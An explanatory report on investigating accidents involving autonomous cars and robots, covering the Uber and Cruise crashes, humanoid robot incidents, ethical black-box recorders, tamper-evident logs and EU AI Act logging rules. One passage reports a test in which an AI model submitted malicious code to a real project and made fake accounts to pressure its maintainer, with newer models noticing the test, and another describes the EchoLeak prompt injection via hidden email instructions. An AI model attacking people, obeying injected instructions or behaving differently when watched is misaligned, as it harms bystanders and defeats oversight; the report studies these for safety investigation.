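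The car's forward video could have misled investigators about what the operator was able to see. Herzberg becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact, but when investigators went to the road at the same time of night, they found that people could see considerably better than the recording suggested.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but Uber's system switched both off whenever it was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. This was a form of counterfactual replay, and varying her speed and angle showed that the result did not depend on one exact path. However, the simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo was testing its own product. The system's specified speed range for pedestrians also ended at 43 mph, about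 the speed of the car when the simulated braking began.

Uber could not simply have left Volvo's system on alongside its own. According to the two companies, the systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals, and the car's brake unit could not choose between conflicting commands. The NTSB criticised Uber for removing a layer of protection without fully replacing it. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warning and braking available while its own system was driving. Fortune reported that Uber also told the NTSB its newer software would have recognised Herzberg and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

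Investigators then looked at decisions Uber had made before the trip. Less than five months earlier, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. According to Fortune, the unit that tested the cars had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. The NTSB found that Uber had not done enough to assess risks, supervise operators or counter automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

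The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the operator's failure to watch the road. It lists as contributing causes Uber's three failings, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The statement does not mention that the software discarded Herzberg's earlier movements every time her label changed, although a separate finding criticises Uber for failing to manage the risk from such limitations. Naming the operator first resembles the missed-check rule, which assigns a failure to whoever was supposed to catch it. A manufacturer that read only the first sentence of the probable cause might replace the operator and leave the software unchanged.

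### San Francisco: a misread collision and a second movement

On the night of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when oncoming traffic made her stop in front of a Nissan. Its driver hit her and fled. The impact threw her in front of an empty driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her along the road.

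Cruise commissioned two reports, one on its dealings with regulators from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one on the technical causes from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their timelines:

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian meet, but the software does not consider a collision between them |
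| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 | The taxi's software drops its track of her |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote workers connect to the taxi |
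| 5.8 | Slipping wheels trigger a stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

Pulling over would have made more sense after a real side impact, when moving out of traffic can reduce the risk of another crash. With a person under the car, it was much more dangerous than staying still. As in the jug incident, a false report made a dangerous order look reasonable. The side-impact classification depended on tracking the pedestrian just before impact, when she was so close that the car's own body largely hid her from its laser sensors. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports Exponent's finding that the misclassification led the taxi to pull over. Koopman writes that a mapping error also contributed to the movement.

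The software had other evidence it could have used. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The front left wheel spun because her body was resisting the taxi's movement. The wheel spin eventually stopped the taxi, which might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet, but the software did not connect the spin with a trapped person.

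The taxi began its second movement a twentieth of a second after stopping, before remote workers connected, so they could not have prevented it. Koopman argues that the taxi should at least have waited for them to authorise any further movement. This criticism applies even if the collision classifier was good, because an accurate classifier will still sometimes be wrong, and waiting a few seconds would have let a person look at the cameras.

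Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so an investigator who looked only for broken parts would have found nothing to repair. Koopman calls the problems functional insufficiencies, meaning that the parts worked as designed but the design could not handle the situation.

The law firm wrote that the accident would not have happened without the Nissan's driver. Koopman accepts this as "narrowly true", but the same test identifies other causes. According to Exponent's analysis, the taxi would have avoided the pedestrian if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. The dragging would not have happened if the taxi hadn't pulled over, though the first injuries would have. Koopman also points out that earlier, while the pedestrian was crossing the taxi's lane, the taxi more than doubled its speed because its software predicted that she would be gone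 by the time it arrived. California's rules require drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk.

### How Cruise's account was corrected

Cruise briefed regulators and city officials the next day. By then more than 100 employees knew that the taxi had dragged the pedestrian, according to the law firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. The staff giving the briefings planned to play a full video without describing what it showed. In three of the meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing it clearly, and the staff did not mention the dragging. The company showed journalists a shorter video that ended before its taxi hit the pedestrian.

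The report attributes this partly to a preoccupation with correcting the media's false impression that the taxi, not the Nissan, had hit her first. The correction was accurate, but it helped to hide the dragging, which was a second cause of harm. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise acknowledges in a public statement that the department did so partly because it believed the company had failed to disclose the second movement. Cruise hired the law firm the following day.

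The law firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, access that an outsider would struggle to get. It did not interview the regulators, and it could not determine for certain which video Cruise had shown the Department of Motor Vehicles. It could tell which employees had opened the incident database, but not whether they had looked at the photographs showing that the taxi had moved. Fortune (2024) reports that the internal investigation also did not establish exactly what the remote workers saw that evening. The firm excluded the safety of the cars from its review.

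The firm's clients were Cruise and GM. Smith (2024) observed that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* quotes the report's conclusion that the evidence reviewed so far did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted in an agreement with the US Department of Justice that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. A company's own inquiry can be thorough and useful, but others need to be able to check it against evidence the company did not select.

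### Santa Monica: an investigation still under way

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a more recent crash. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old pupil got out of a car in a queue near her school in Santa Monica, California. She moved quickly into the road between that car and the one in front. An empty Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

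The NTSB published this account less than six weeks after the crash. It used video from a school security camera as well as from the Waymo car, so investigators do not have to rely on the company to know how the child moved. Waymo and the Santa Monica police are parties to the investigation. NHTSA opened a separate evaluation (PE26001) five days after the crash. NHTSA regulates vehicle defects and can order changes to a whole fleet, whereas the NTSB can only recommend them.

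The Waymo car stopped almost immediately and stayed in its lane. A remote worker in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. In San Francisco, by contrast, the taxi moved before anyone could look at the scene.

The preliminary account leaves out when the software first detected the child, how it classified her and how fast the car was going when it hit her. These details could greatly affect the findings. At 17 mph a car covers about 3.8 m in half a second, and with firm braking it can stop in about 4.1 m. If the software could have detected the child half a second earlier, the car might have stopped in time or hit her at a much lower speed. If she had only just become visible when the software detected her, investigators would look instead at whether 17 mph was too fast beside a line of stopped cars at a school. The crash happened in a 25 mph zone, about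 40 feet beyond a 15 mph zone.

On 7 September 2026 the NTSB's page still listed every aspect of the crash as under investigation, and a news search on 6 December found no later result.

### What a workplace record leaves out

Public records of robot injuries at work can contain much less detail. The Machine Record, a register of incidents with commercial robots, reproduces a four-sentence entry from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) under the title *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*. On the morning of 5 February 2019, an employee who was troubleshooting a laser entered the machine and closed its interlocked door. The robotic arm ruptured the employee's intestines, and they went to hospital.

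The entry gives the task, the injury and one strong clue, which is that the door was closed from inside. An interlock normally stops a machine while its door is open, so closing the door may have allowed the arm to move. But the entry doesn't record whether the arm moved for that reason, whether a colleague restarted the machine or whether a program resumed by itself. It also leaves out the robot's make, its software and the commands it received, so readers can't tell whether a language model was planning the arm's movements.

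OSHA's inspectors may know much more than the public summary contains. The summary is still useful for prevention, because a lock that kept the power off while someone was inside would protect against all three possibilities. The summary resembles several of the 42 entries that Du and Chen compiled, in which machines started unexpectedly during maintenance. Such entries can show that a safeguard was missing, but they are rarely enough to identify which layer sent the command.

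### Humanoid robots that kicked people

In June 2026 a video of a humanoid robot kicking a small boy in the stomach spread around the world. The robot had been performing martial arts at an amusement park in Urumqi, in China's Xinjiang region. News reports said that the boy was not seriously hurt, and identified the robot as a G1 from the Chinese company Unitree. They gave differing accounts of what was controlling it:

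- The boy's parents said that staff were operating the robot and that it was not autonomous, according to RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), from a Russian state broadcaster.
- Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, describes shows of this kind as performances of programmed moves.
- Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, has a subheading in which engineers say that the robot was functioning "as intended", but the article names no engineer and gives no source for the words.

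The first two accounts may both be right, because an operator could have pressed a button that started a programmed kick. In that case the operator chose the moment, a programmer had chosen the movement, and perhaps no software checked whether a child was within reach. But none of these reports mentions a language model, and they do not establish what was controlling the robot, because none cites a log, a record of the operator's commands or an official finding.

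A time-stamped record from the remote control could resolve much of the uncertainty about the cause. If the operator pressed a button just before the kick, the robot was probably following a command. If nobody had pressed anything for a minute, an investigator would look for a longer programmed routine, an autonomous decision or a fault. Figures for the robot's strength can't help identify the cause. Lim gives a kicking force of about 100 newtons and Prada a joint torque of more than 100 newton metres, but these are different quantities, and neither is a measurement of the kick that hit the boy.

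The park also had no barrier, and many children were standing close to the robot, according to the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊 (*5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人*, 2026). A barrier that kept the boy out of reach would have prevented the injury, whichever account of how the robot was controlled is correct. The park could therefore put one up before anyone identified the other causes.

The same article describes a case with an official explanation but little published evidence. In November 2025, a Unitree robot at a science museum in Xiangyang kicked a five-year-old girl in the face and knocked out four of her teeth. The museum said that the operator was still in training, had misjudged the safe distance and had operated the robot wrongly. The family repeatedly asked for the operator's qualifications and training records, but nobody produced them.

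Blaming "operator error" leaves out who let a trainee run the robot near a kindergarten group without a barrier, even if that term accurately describes the last action before the kick. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 reported in *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026) that staff had been testing the robot before the show opened to the public. When a reporter asked whether anyone had modified the robot's software, the company running the show replied only that it provided operating services. The company has since settled with the family on undisclosed terms. Local authorities said the girl's parents were satisfied with the outcome, but other museums can't learn from the settlement whether the software contributed.

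In another test, on 7 September 2026, a humanoid robot in Shaoxing kicked the remote control out of its operator's hand. The operator dodged a second kick, and no one was injured. According to RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026), the developers suggested that either feedback in the control system had failed or a motion sensor was badly calibrated. Faults in either layer could produce the same visible movement, so investigators could compare the sensor's readings with the leg's position in the video. They would suspect the sensor if its readings were wrong before the kick, and the controller if the readings were right but the motor commands did not respond to them properly.

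### Replaying an accident with a language-model planner

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's inquiry into a language model's actions during one of the institute's own tests, in which nobody was physically hurt. In that test, in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. One possible explanation was that the model had not understood that its target was a real person with no part in the test. The institute replayed the scenario with this information added, but the model attacked just as often, even though it often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. Missing information was therefore not a sufficient explanation. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also stated more often that they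 were being tested, which makes it harder to know how they would behave outside a test. An investigator who replayed the jug incident with the words "this is a real resident" would face the same difficulty if the planner recognised the replay as a test.

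## What a robot needs to record

Uber's car recorded how its software labelled Elaine Herzberg at each moment before the Tempe crash, so the NTSB could reconstruct the sequence. The news reports about humanoid robots kicking children cite no such record. Large aircraft have carried flight recorders since 1958. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory and Marina Jirotka of the University of Oxford proposed an equivalent for robots. They called it an ethical black box because they think it would be unethical to put robots among people without one.

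### From the proposal to a draft standard

The recorder would continuously store what a robot senses, decides and does. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) lists what it should store for Pepper, a humanoid robot that talks to people, including camera images, sound, motor commands, joint positions, battery level, internet connection and high-level decisions. Ideally, the recorder would keep both the sound of a spoken command and the text that speech recognition produced from it.

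A draft standard followed from Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. One record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person, and a second gives the number and dates of the stored records. The rest hold operating data:

- commanded and actual motor positions
- touch, infrared, line-following, motion and temperature readings
- sound clips and camera images
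- text commands and the robot's replies
- a code for each decision, with a reason if there is one
- battery level and WiFi strength
- anything the manufacturer wants to add

When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. Every item in the list is optional except housekeeping entries such as the time and a checksum, so a robot could comply without storing any images or decisions.

The suggested default is to store motor positions every 2 seconds and images every 10 seconds. If recording began with the instruction in the jug incident, the recorder would store the gripper's position at 8 s and 10 s and miss both the slip at 9.4 s and the scald at 9.9 s. It would store images only at 0 s and 10 s. *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) describes the draft as incomplete because it covers only the data and their format.

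### Three mock accidents

The researchers tested the recorder in RoboTIPS, a project that staged robot accidents and had volunteers investigate them. In the first, an elderly person lies injured on a kitchen floor while a Pepper robot that should have called for help wanders about. For the pilot in April 2022, five laboratory staff played the injured man, a neighbour, a paramedic, a cleaner and the housing manager. Only the man playing the victim knew the whole story. Two Oxford researchers inspected the scene, read the log and interviewed everyone. According to Winfield, they correctly worked out the robot's part, although the witnesses were not always reliable. RoboTIPS (2025) reports that two specialists, in accident investigation and robot safety, also worked out the robot's part correctly at the full event that July.

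The second case, in June 2023, concerned a girl's unhealthy attachment to a toy robot dog whose behaviour a software virus had changed. The team staged only the investigation, partly because acting out psychological harm to a child raised ethical problems. The investigators used both testimony and the log to find the cause of the dog's behaviour.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes the third in more detail. A warehouse worker, Paul, wears a powered suit that helps him lift boxes. He scuffles with a colleague, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then goes back to work alone, against his manager's advice. The suit loses power, a box hits him in the face and he collapses. The recorder was supposed to store 12 values every second, covering the suit's muscle sensors, the decisions based on them, and the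 position, torque and temperature of each elbow. A fault on the day stopped it from capturing any muscle-sensor data.

| | Mike's fall | Paul's fall |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses supplied | The argument and the physical contact, but conflicting accounts of a push | Paul's decision to carry on without a supervisor |
| The log supplied | No movement of the suit's arms during the scuffle | All values dropping to zero as he fell |
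| Missing | Muscle-sensor data, which might have shown whether Paul tried to push | A signal that the recorder itself was still working |
| Confidence | Low | High |

The paper calls the zeros unambiguous evidence of a power loss. But a broken recorder could also have produced them, as emerged in the debriefing. The researchers had cut the power on purpose, so the conclusion was correct, but the log alone did not establish it. Winfield and colleagues therefore recommend a "heartbeat", a regular entry that confirms the robot is switched on and working.

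The investigators also found the log hard to read and wanted a tool to play it back and an expert on exoskeletons. In retrospect, they would have read the log before interviewing witnesses so they could ask more specific questions. But they warned that a log can be persuasive but misleading, because it covers only part of what happened. For similar reasons, Webb, Jirotka and colleagues argue in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots* that investigators should not treat a robot's account of its own actions as neutral.

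These trials show that investigators can use such a log, but they don't show how much it improves the findings, because every team had one. The same specialist, Carl Macrae, led the investigations in all three scenarios (Winfield, 2024, *New paper*). Pepper followed a fixed routine and the exoskeleton responded to its wearer's muscles, so neither trial tested recording a language-model planner.

### What a language-model planner adds

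The draft standard's decision code suits a small wheeled robot that turns left because it has detected an obstacle. A planner's order can depend on anything in the message it received, and people and models that read logs make more mistakes when that message is missing. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what developers of software agents should keep. For a robot's planner, this would include:

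- the complete message, including the standing instructions, the user's request, perception's reports and the images supplied
- the output, and the written reasoning where it is available
- every function call, with its result and any error
- the exact model version, temperature and random seed
- the inputs and outputs of the surrounding software, such as filters
- a history of changes to the model and that software

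A manufacturer could also record in the change history who chose settings such as the 15 N force limit, and why. Investigators of the jug incident could then judge whether that person had breached a duty.

Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for such records with EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public information doesn't show whether the model mistook the instructions for a user's request or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Microsoft has fixed the weakness, but outsiders need the assistant's logs and reasoning to judge whether the fix addresses the cause.

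The log should also include orders that never reached the motors. Suppose the planner in the jug incident had ordered a check and a filter had blocked it. A log of only completed actions would look the same as if the planner had never ordered the check, and investigators would blame the planner instead of the filter.

Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, proposes also recording the options a robot's software considered and why it rejected them. In one example, a simulated warehouse robot stops for a worker 1.5 m away and records that it would have slowed down instead of stopping if the worker had been at least 2 m away. Over 500 simulated decisions, the log linked 98.6% of the factors behind them to sensor readings. Temel chose how often the simulated sensors and log entries failed, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the log would work on a real robot. If a language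 model does the planning, its list of rejected options would also be written reasoning, which may not match how it made the decision. A filter's record of a blocked order is stronger evidence because the filter did receive that order.

### A log for each layer

The table applies these proposals to the robot in the jug incident.

| Layer | What to record | How often | Question that nobody could answer without it |
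|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Original audio, transcript, and standing instructions with author and version | Every instruction | Did the robot mishear the care worker? |
| Planner | Everything in the list above | Every exchange | Did the planner receive the score of 0.58, or only "empty"? |
| Filters on the plan | Each rejected order and the reason | Every rejection | Did the planner order a check that a filter blocked? |
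| Perception | Images, labels, positions, scores and software version | Every report, about 10 a second | Was the image unclear, or did perception misread a clear one? |
| Fixed skill or action model | The step, the image used and its time, random numbers, and planned movements | Every prediction | Did the arm act on an old image? |
| Controller | Commanded and measured positions and forces, and motor currents | Every cycle, about 100 a second | Did the gripper reach the force it was told to apply? |
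| Safety layer | Limits in force, and every stop or reduction | Every cycle and every intervention | Did a limit hold the grip at 15 N, or was the motor weak? |
| All | A heartbeat and each clock's offset | Once a second | Did nothing happen, or did the recorder fail? |

The offset shows how far a device's clock differs from the recorder's. To measure it, the recorder sends a message at time t₀ by its own clock. The device receives it at t₁ and replies at t₂ by the device's clock, and the reply arrives at t₃ by the recorder's clock. If the messages take equally long in both directions, then

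offset = ((t₁ − t₀) + (t₂ − t₃)) / 2.

If the four times are 0, 530, 532 and 22 milliseconds, the device's clock is 520 milliseconds ahead. The messages spent 20 milliseconds in transit in total, so the error is at most 10 milliseconds, even if the two directions took different times. If the gripper's clock were ahead by this much and nobody corrected for it, the log would show the slip after the scald.

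With a complete log, investigators of the jug incident would find the score of 0.58 and the checking rule in the planner's message. They would find no order for a check, carried out or blocked. They could look for steam in the image that perception had misread. If the gripper's measured force matched the 15 N limit, they could rule out a weak motor. They would still need witnesses to learn what the care worker knew about the jug.

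### How much storage one hour needs

This estimate uses invented but plausible data sizes for a robot with one camera, one microphone and eight motors. A megabyte (MB) is a million bytes.

| Record | Calculation for 3,600 seconds | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images | 10 a second × 50,000 bytes | 1,800 MB |
| Copies sent to the planner | 1 a second × 50,000 bytes | 180 MB |
| Sound | 16,000 samples a second × 2 bytes | 115 MB |
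| Controller | 100 cycles a second × 104 bytes | 37 MB |
| Perception's reports | 10 a second × 1,000 bytes | 36 MB |
| Planner's text | 1 exchange every 2 seconds × 20,000 bytes | 36 MB |
| Safety layer | 100 cycles a second × 20 bytes | 7 MB |
| Planned movements | 20 a second × 40 bytes | 3 MB |
| **Total** | | **2,214 MB, or about 2.2 GB** |

A one-terabyte drive would hold the log from almost 19 days of continuous operation. Images make up 89% of that log. Without images and sound, it would take up 119 MB an hour, within the 70 to 175 MB that Temel estimates for a robot making ten decisions a second.

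Compressed images save space but may not give the same result when an investigator runs perception on them again. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) recommends recording sensor data without loss of detail if possible. Uncompressed colour images of 640 by 480 pixels, with three bytes per pixel and ten images a second, would take 33 GB an hour. A compromise would be to keep uncompressed images only for the last few minutes.

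### What tamper evidence can and cannot prove

One of the companies involved in an accident will often hold the log. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), which describes a recorder for software agents, argues that a log anyone can edit is not evidence, because an altered record looks exactly like a genuine one.

The usual protection relies on a hash, a short code like the digest that Joy recorded for a model file, which changes if anything in the data changes. Designers of hash functions aim to make it impractical to find other data with the same code. *Traceable World State* (2026), a logging system for robots, calculates the hash of each entry as

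hᵢ = SHA256(C(vᵢ, i, hᵢ₋₁, uᵢ)),

where vᵢ is the version of the log format, i the entry's number, hᵢ₋₁ the previous entry's hash and uᵢ the new data. C writes them in a standard form, and SHA256 is the hash function. Suppose someone changes perception's score from 0.58 to 0.98 in entry 40. The entry no longer matches its hash. If the forger recalculates that hash, entry 41 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. The checksum in the 2022 draft standard gives no such protection. It can reveal accidental damage, but a forger could simply recalculate it.

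Even with a hash chain, someone who controls the whole log can delete it or build a new one. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) therefore signs the latest hash at intervals or deposits it with a separate service. Anyone can then compare the log with the deposited hash, but entries added since the last deposit can still be changed without detection. With one deposit a minute, a forger who acted before the next one could rewrite the entire ten-second jug incident. For high-risk uses, *AuthGuard-R* suggests a deposit after every action that needs special permission.

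A company's signature on its logs is of limited use if the company is a party to the dispute, since it could sign a false version. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes this objection to logs that depend on trusting their operator. A dishonest operator could also show different versions to different people. *NovaFabric* (2026), an earlier paper about Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system, addresses this by having independent witnesses sign each checkpoint. *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (2023) accepts that nobody can stop an intruder with full control of a machine from tampering with its logs, and aims only to make the tampering noticeable by keeping the necessary keys in separate hardware.

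A valid signature shows that someone with a particular key signed the record, and an independent timestamp shows that the record existed by a certain time. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's software can report a record as intact but not trusted, for example if nobody can establish who owns the key.

None of these methods shows that a recorded statement was true. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) points out that protecting messages inside a robot does not establish that their data match the robot's physical state. A signed entry that wrongly reported the jug as empty would still be authentic. A hash chain also cannot reveal an event that no layer reported to the recorder. The same limits apply to the signed messages in Audita, which Du and Chen describe as a successor to the ethical black box.

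### What investigators can examine, and what disappears first

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, organise investigations by how much of an AI system the investigator can reach. In the jug incident, the levels might look like this:

| Access to the planner | What the investigator has | Who might have it | What they could test |
|---|---|---|---|
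| Full (white box) | Weights, training data and settings, as well as logs | The planner's developer | Whether training examples taught the planner to skip checks |
| Partial (grey box) | Messages, outputs, function calls and settings, but no weights | The robot's manufacturer | Whether the planner usually skips the check when it receives the same message |
| None (black box) | Inputs and behaviour visible from outside | The resident's lawyer | Whether similar requests lead to similar behaviour |

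Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the consequences with an invented financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. Its developer can, with high confidence, trace the behaviour to corrupted training examples. The firm using it can reconstruct the events with medium confidence, while a regulator working from outside can only establish that the behaviour was harmful and systematic. The researchers based these ratings on their own judgement and have not tested their procedure on a collection of real investigations. They also warn that even methods needing full access indicate a cause but do not automatically prove it.

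They rank the evidence by how quickly it disappears, starting with the shortest-lived:

1. internal activity in the processors running the model
2. the complete message given to the model
3. network messages and function calls in transit
4. the memory of the computer running the surrounding software
5. logs of requests and answers
6. document collections that the model searches
7. records of the agent's actions, and its stored memories
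8. the model's weights
9. training data and the record of how the developer produced the model

Investigators can usually recover the first three only if someone set up the recording before the accident. The last two survive longest and may best explain a fault, but the developer usually keeps them, so the people harmed tend to have the least access to them.

In a care home, physical evidence may disappear before the logs do, as when spilled water dries or someone washes the jug. Switching off the robot erases whatever was only in its working memory, but leaving it on may let new records overwrite those of the accident. A button that immediately saves a protected copy of this data would let staff help the resident first and deal with the robot afterwards.

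If the planner runs on a developer's servers, the developer may delete its copy of the messages. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. If a resident's family complained two months after an incident, the manufacturer's log might be the only one left.

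The developer may also have replaced the model since the accident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between an answer and the exact model and settings that produced it. Without that link, an outsider who tests the model later usually can't establish that it is the same one that directed the robot.

### Privacy, cost, secrecy and security

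The most serious objection is that a recorder in a home or care home would film and listen to people in their most private moments, including visitors who never agreed to it. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting only redacted logs in incident reports and giving investigators the complete logs on request. *AuthGuard-R* recommends encrypting sensitive entries, restricting who can read them and keeping only what an investigation requires. These measures limit who sees the recordings but don't stop the robot from recording people in private.

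A stronger reply is to keep full detail only around an event. The robot could hold the last ten minutes of images and sound, continuously overwriting anything older, and save them only after a slip, a safety stop or when staff press a button. The button is necessary because the robot may not detect that it has hurt someone.

This approach can miss causes that begin earlier. In the hypothetical 2020 version of the kitchen accident, the log showed that the robot had lost its connection to the home's sensors on and off for 24 hours. Winfield and colleagues note that aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's may keep as little as 30 seconds. A care-home robot could delete images and sound after minutes but keep measurements and the planner's text for weeks, or longer if the law requires it. This would reduce the intrusion on residents but not remove it, because the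 text would still contain some of what they said.

Storage is cheap for one robot but expensive for a large fleet. Temel calculates that 100,000 robots would produce more than 30 petabytes (30 million gigabytes) in six months, even without raw images. Compression might reduce this to between 2 and 5 petabytes, but nobody has tested that at scale. Keeping full detail only around events would also reduce the amount of data. If each robot uploaded one 15-minute recording a month at the rate estimated above, the fleet would send about 55 terabytes (0.055 petabytes).

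Developers may refuse to hand over a model's weights or the code around it because these are trade secrets. Ezell and colleagues propose letting investigators examine them on the developer's premises or through a special interface. A developer could also deposit a hash of each model file with an independent body on the day it is released, so that investigators could later confirm they were testing the same file without taking a copy away.

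The log could also help a burglar by revealing the layout of a home and when its occupant is alone, and the recorder might give an attacker a way into the robot's controls. Encryption reduces the first risk, and the draft standard addresses the second by allowing data to flow only from the robot to the recorder. That rule would also prevent the robot from consulting its recorder to answer "Why did you just do that?", but the robot could use a separate copy of recent entries instead.

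## What the law requires to be recorded, reported and disclosed

To work out what each layer contributed to the jug incident, investigators would need at least the message the planner received, the order it gave and the version of the model that gave it. As of December 2026, none of the laws and standards described here clearly requires the manufacturer of a care-home robot, or anyone else, to keep these records. European Union law comes closest, but much of it does not apply yet, and its most specific recording rules cover safety functions, and the planner may not count as one.

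### Which robots are high-risk under the AI Act

The recording duties in the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) apply to high-risk systems. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) summarises the two ways a system becomes high-risk. The first is to be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU product law requires an outside body to assess before sale. The second is to serve a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as choosing job applicants.

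In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved machinery, which includes robots that clear tables, to a part of the AI Act's product list for which only a few of the Act's articles apply. The articles on logging, retention and incident reports are not among them. Articles 2 and 3 of the regulation instead require the European Commission to write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

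The change addresses a complaint by Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, that the overlap between the two laws created "confusing and tangled requirements" for robots. According to EUROGIP, a French occupational risk organisation, machine manufacturers should no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The change also makes some recent advice out of date, including Temel's, which treats workplace robots as subject to the Act's logging article. That article no longer applies directly to most of them.

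| Robot | Source of the AI requirements | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Care-home robot that clears tables | Machinery Regulation, once the Commission has added them | By 2 August 2028 |
| Robot sold as a medical device that an outside body must assess | AI Act | 2 August 2028 |
| Robot that infers residents' emotions from their faces | AI Act, through Annex III | 2 December 2027 |

The EU postponed the last two dates from 2 August 2027 and 2 August 2026, largely because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Some robots are hard to assign to a single row. *The EU AI Act’s Machinery Exemption*, an article by the law firm Sidley, describes continuing uncertainty about how to classify the AI functions of surgical robots.

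Even for a machine, the new requirements will cover only high-risk AI, and a planner may not qualify. Under the amended Act, AI that serves only convenience or automation is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A planner that can send a robot carrying hot water past a resident seems to fall under that exception and so count as a safety component. But AI is high-risk only if the law also requires an outside body to assess the product. The Machinery Regulation requires this assessment for machine-learning systems only if they have "self-evolving behaviour" and ensure a safety function. A planner that only decides what to carry probably has no safety function, but one that halts the robot when a person approaches, as Gemini Robotics ER 2 did, may have one. Lawyers could also dispute whether a model that stopped learning before it was sold is self-evolving.

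The manufacturer has some influence over the answer, since whether a system has a safety function depends on the purpose the provider gives it. The Commission has issued draft guidelines on classification, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

### What the AI Act's logs would contain

Article 12 requires systems under the AI Act itself to have technology that automatically records events throughout their life. The European Commission's online copy, *Article 12*, gives three purposes for the log: to identify when the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, to help the provider monitor it after sale, and to help the organisation using it monitor its operation. The article sets minimum contents for the log, including the start and end of each use, only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other body features.

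The Act doesn't mention a planner's messages. The appliedAI Institute, which advises on applying the Act, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says the Act requires outcomes, such as traceability, and leaves the design to the provider.

Article 12 does not explicitly require logs to have a link to the version of the system that produced them, so a provider could defend a log with less detail. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a method for finding gaps in compliance, counts the lack of this link as a gap. That is a sensible reading, since one could argue that traceability is impossible without the planner's inputs and version. Suppose the robot recorded only "grip lost, 9.4 s" and "emergency button, 11.0 s". Those entries would identify a risky situation but would not show whether the planner had received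 the score of 0.58. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) warns that a record can satisfy the letter of the logging duty and still be unable to support a finding.

A more detailed log could also miss how people contributed to an incident. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are insufficient where people and AI share the work. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. In the jug incident, such a log might not show whether the care worker thought someone else was responsible for watching the robot.

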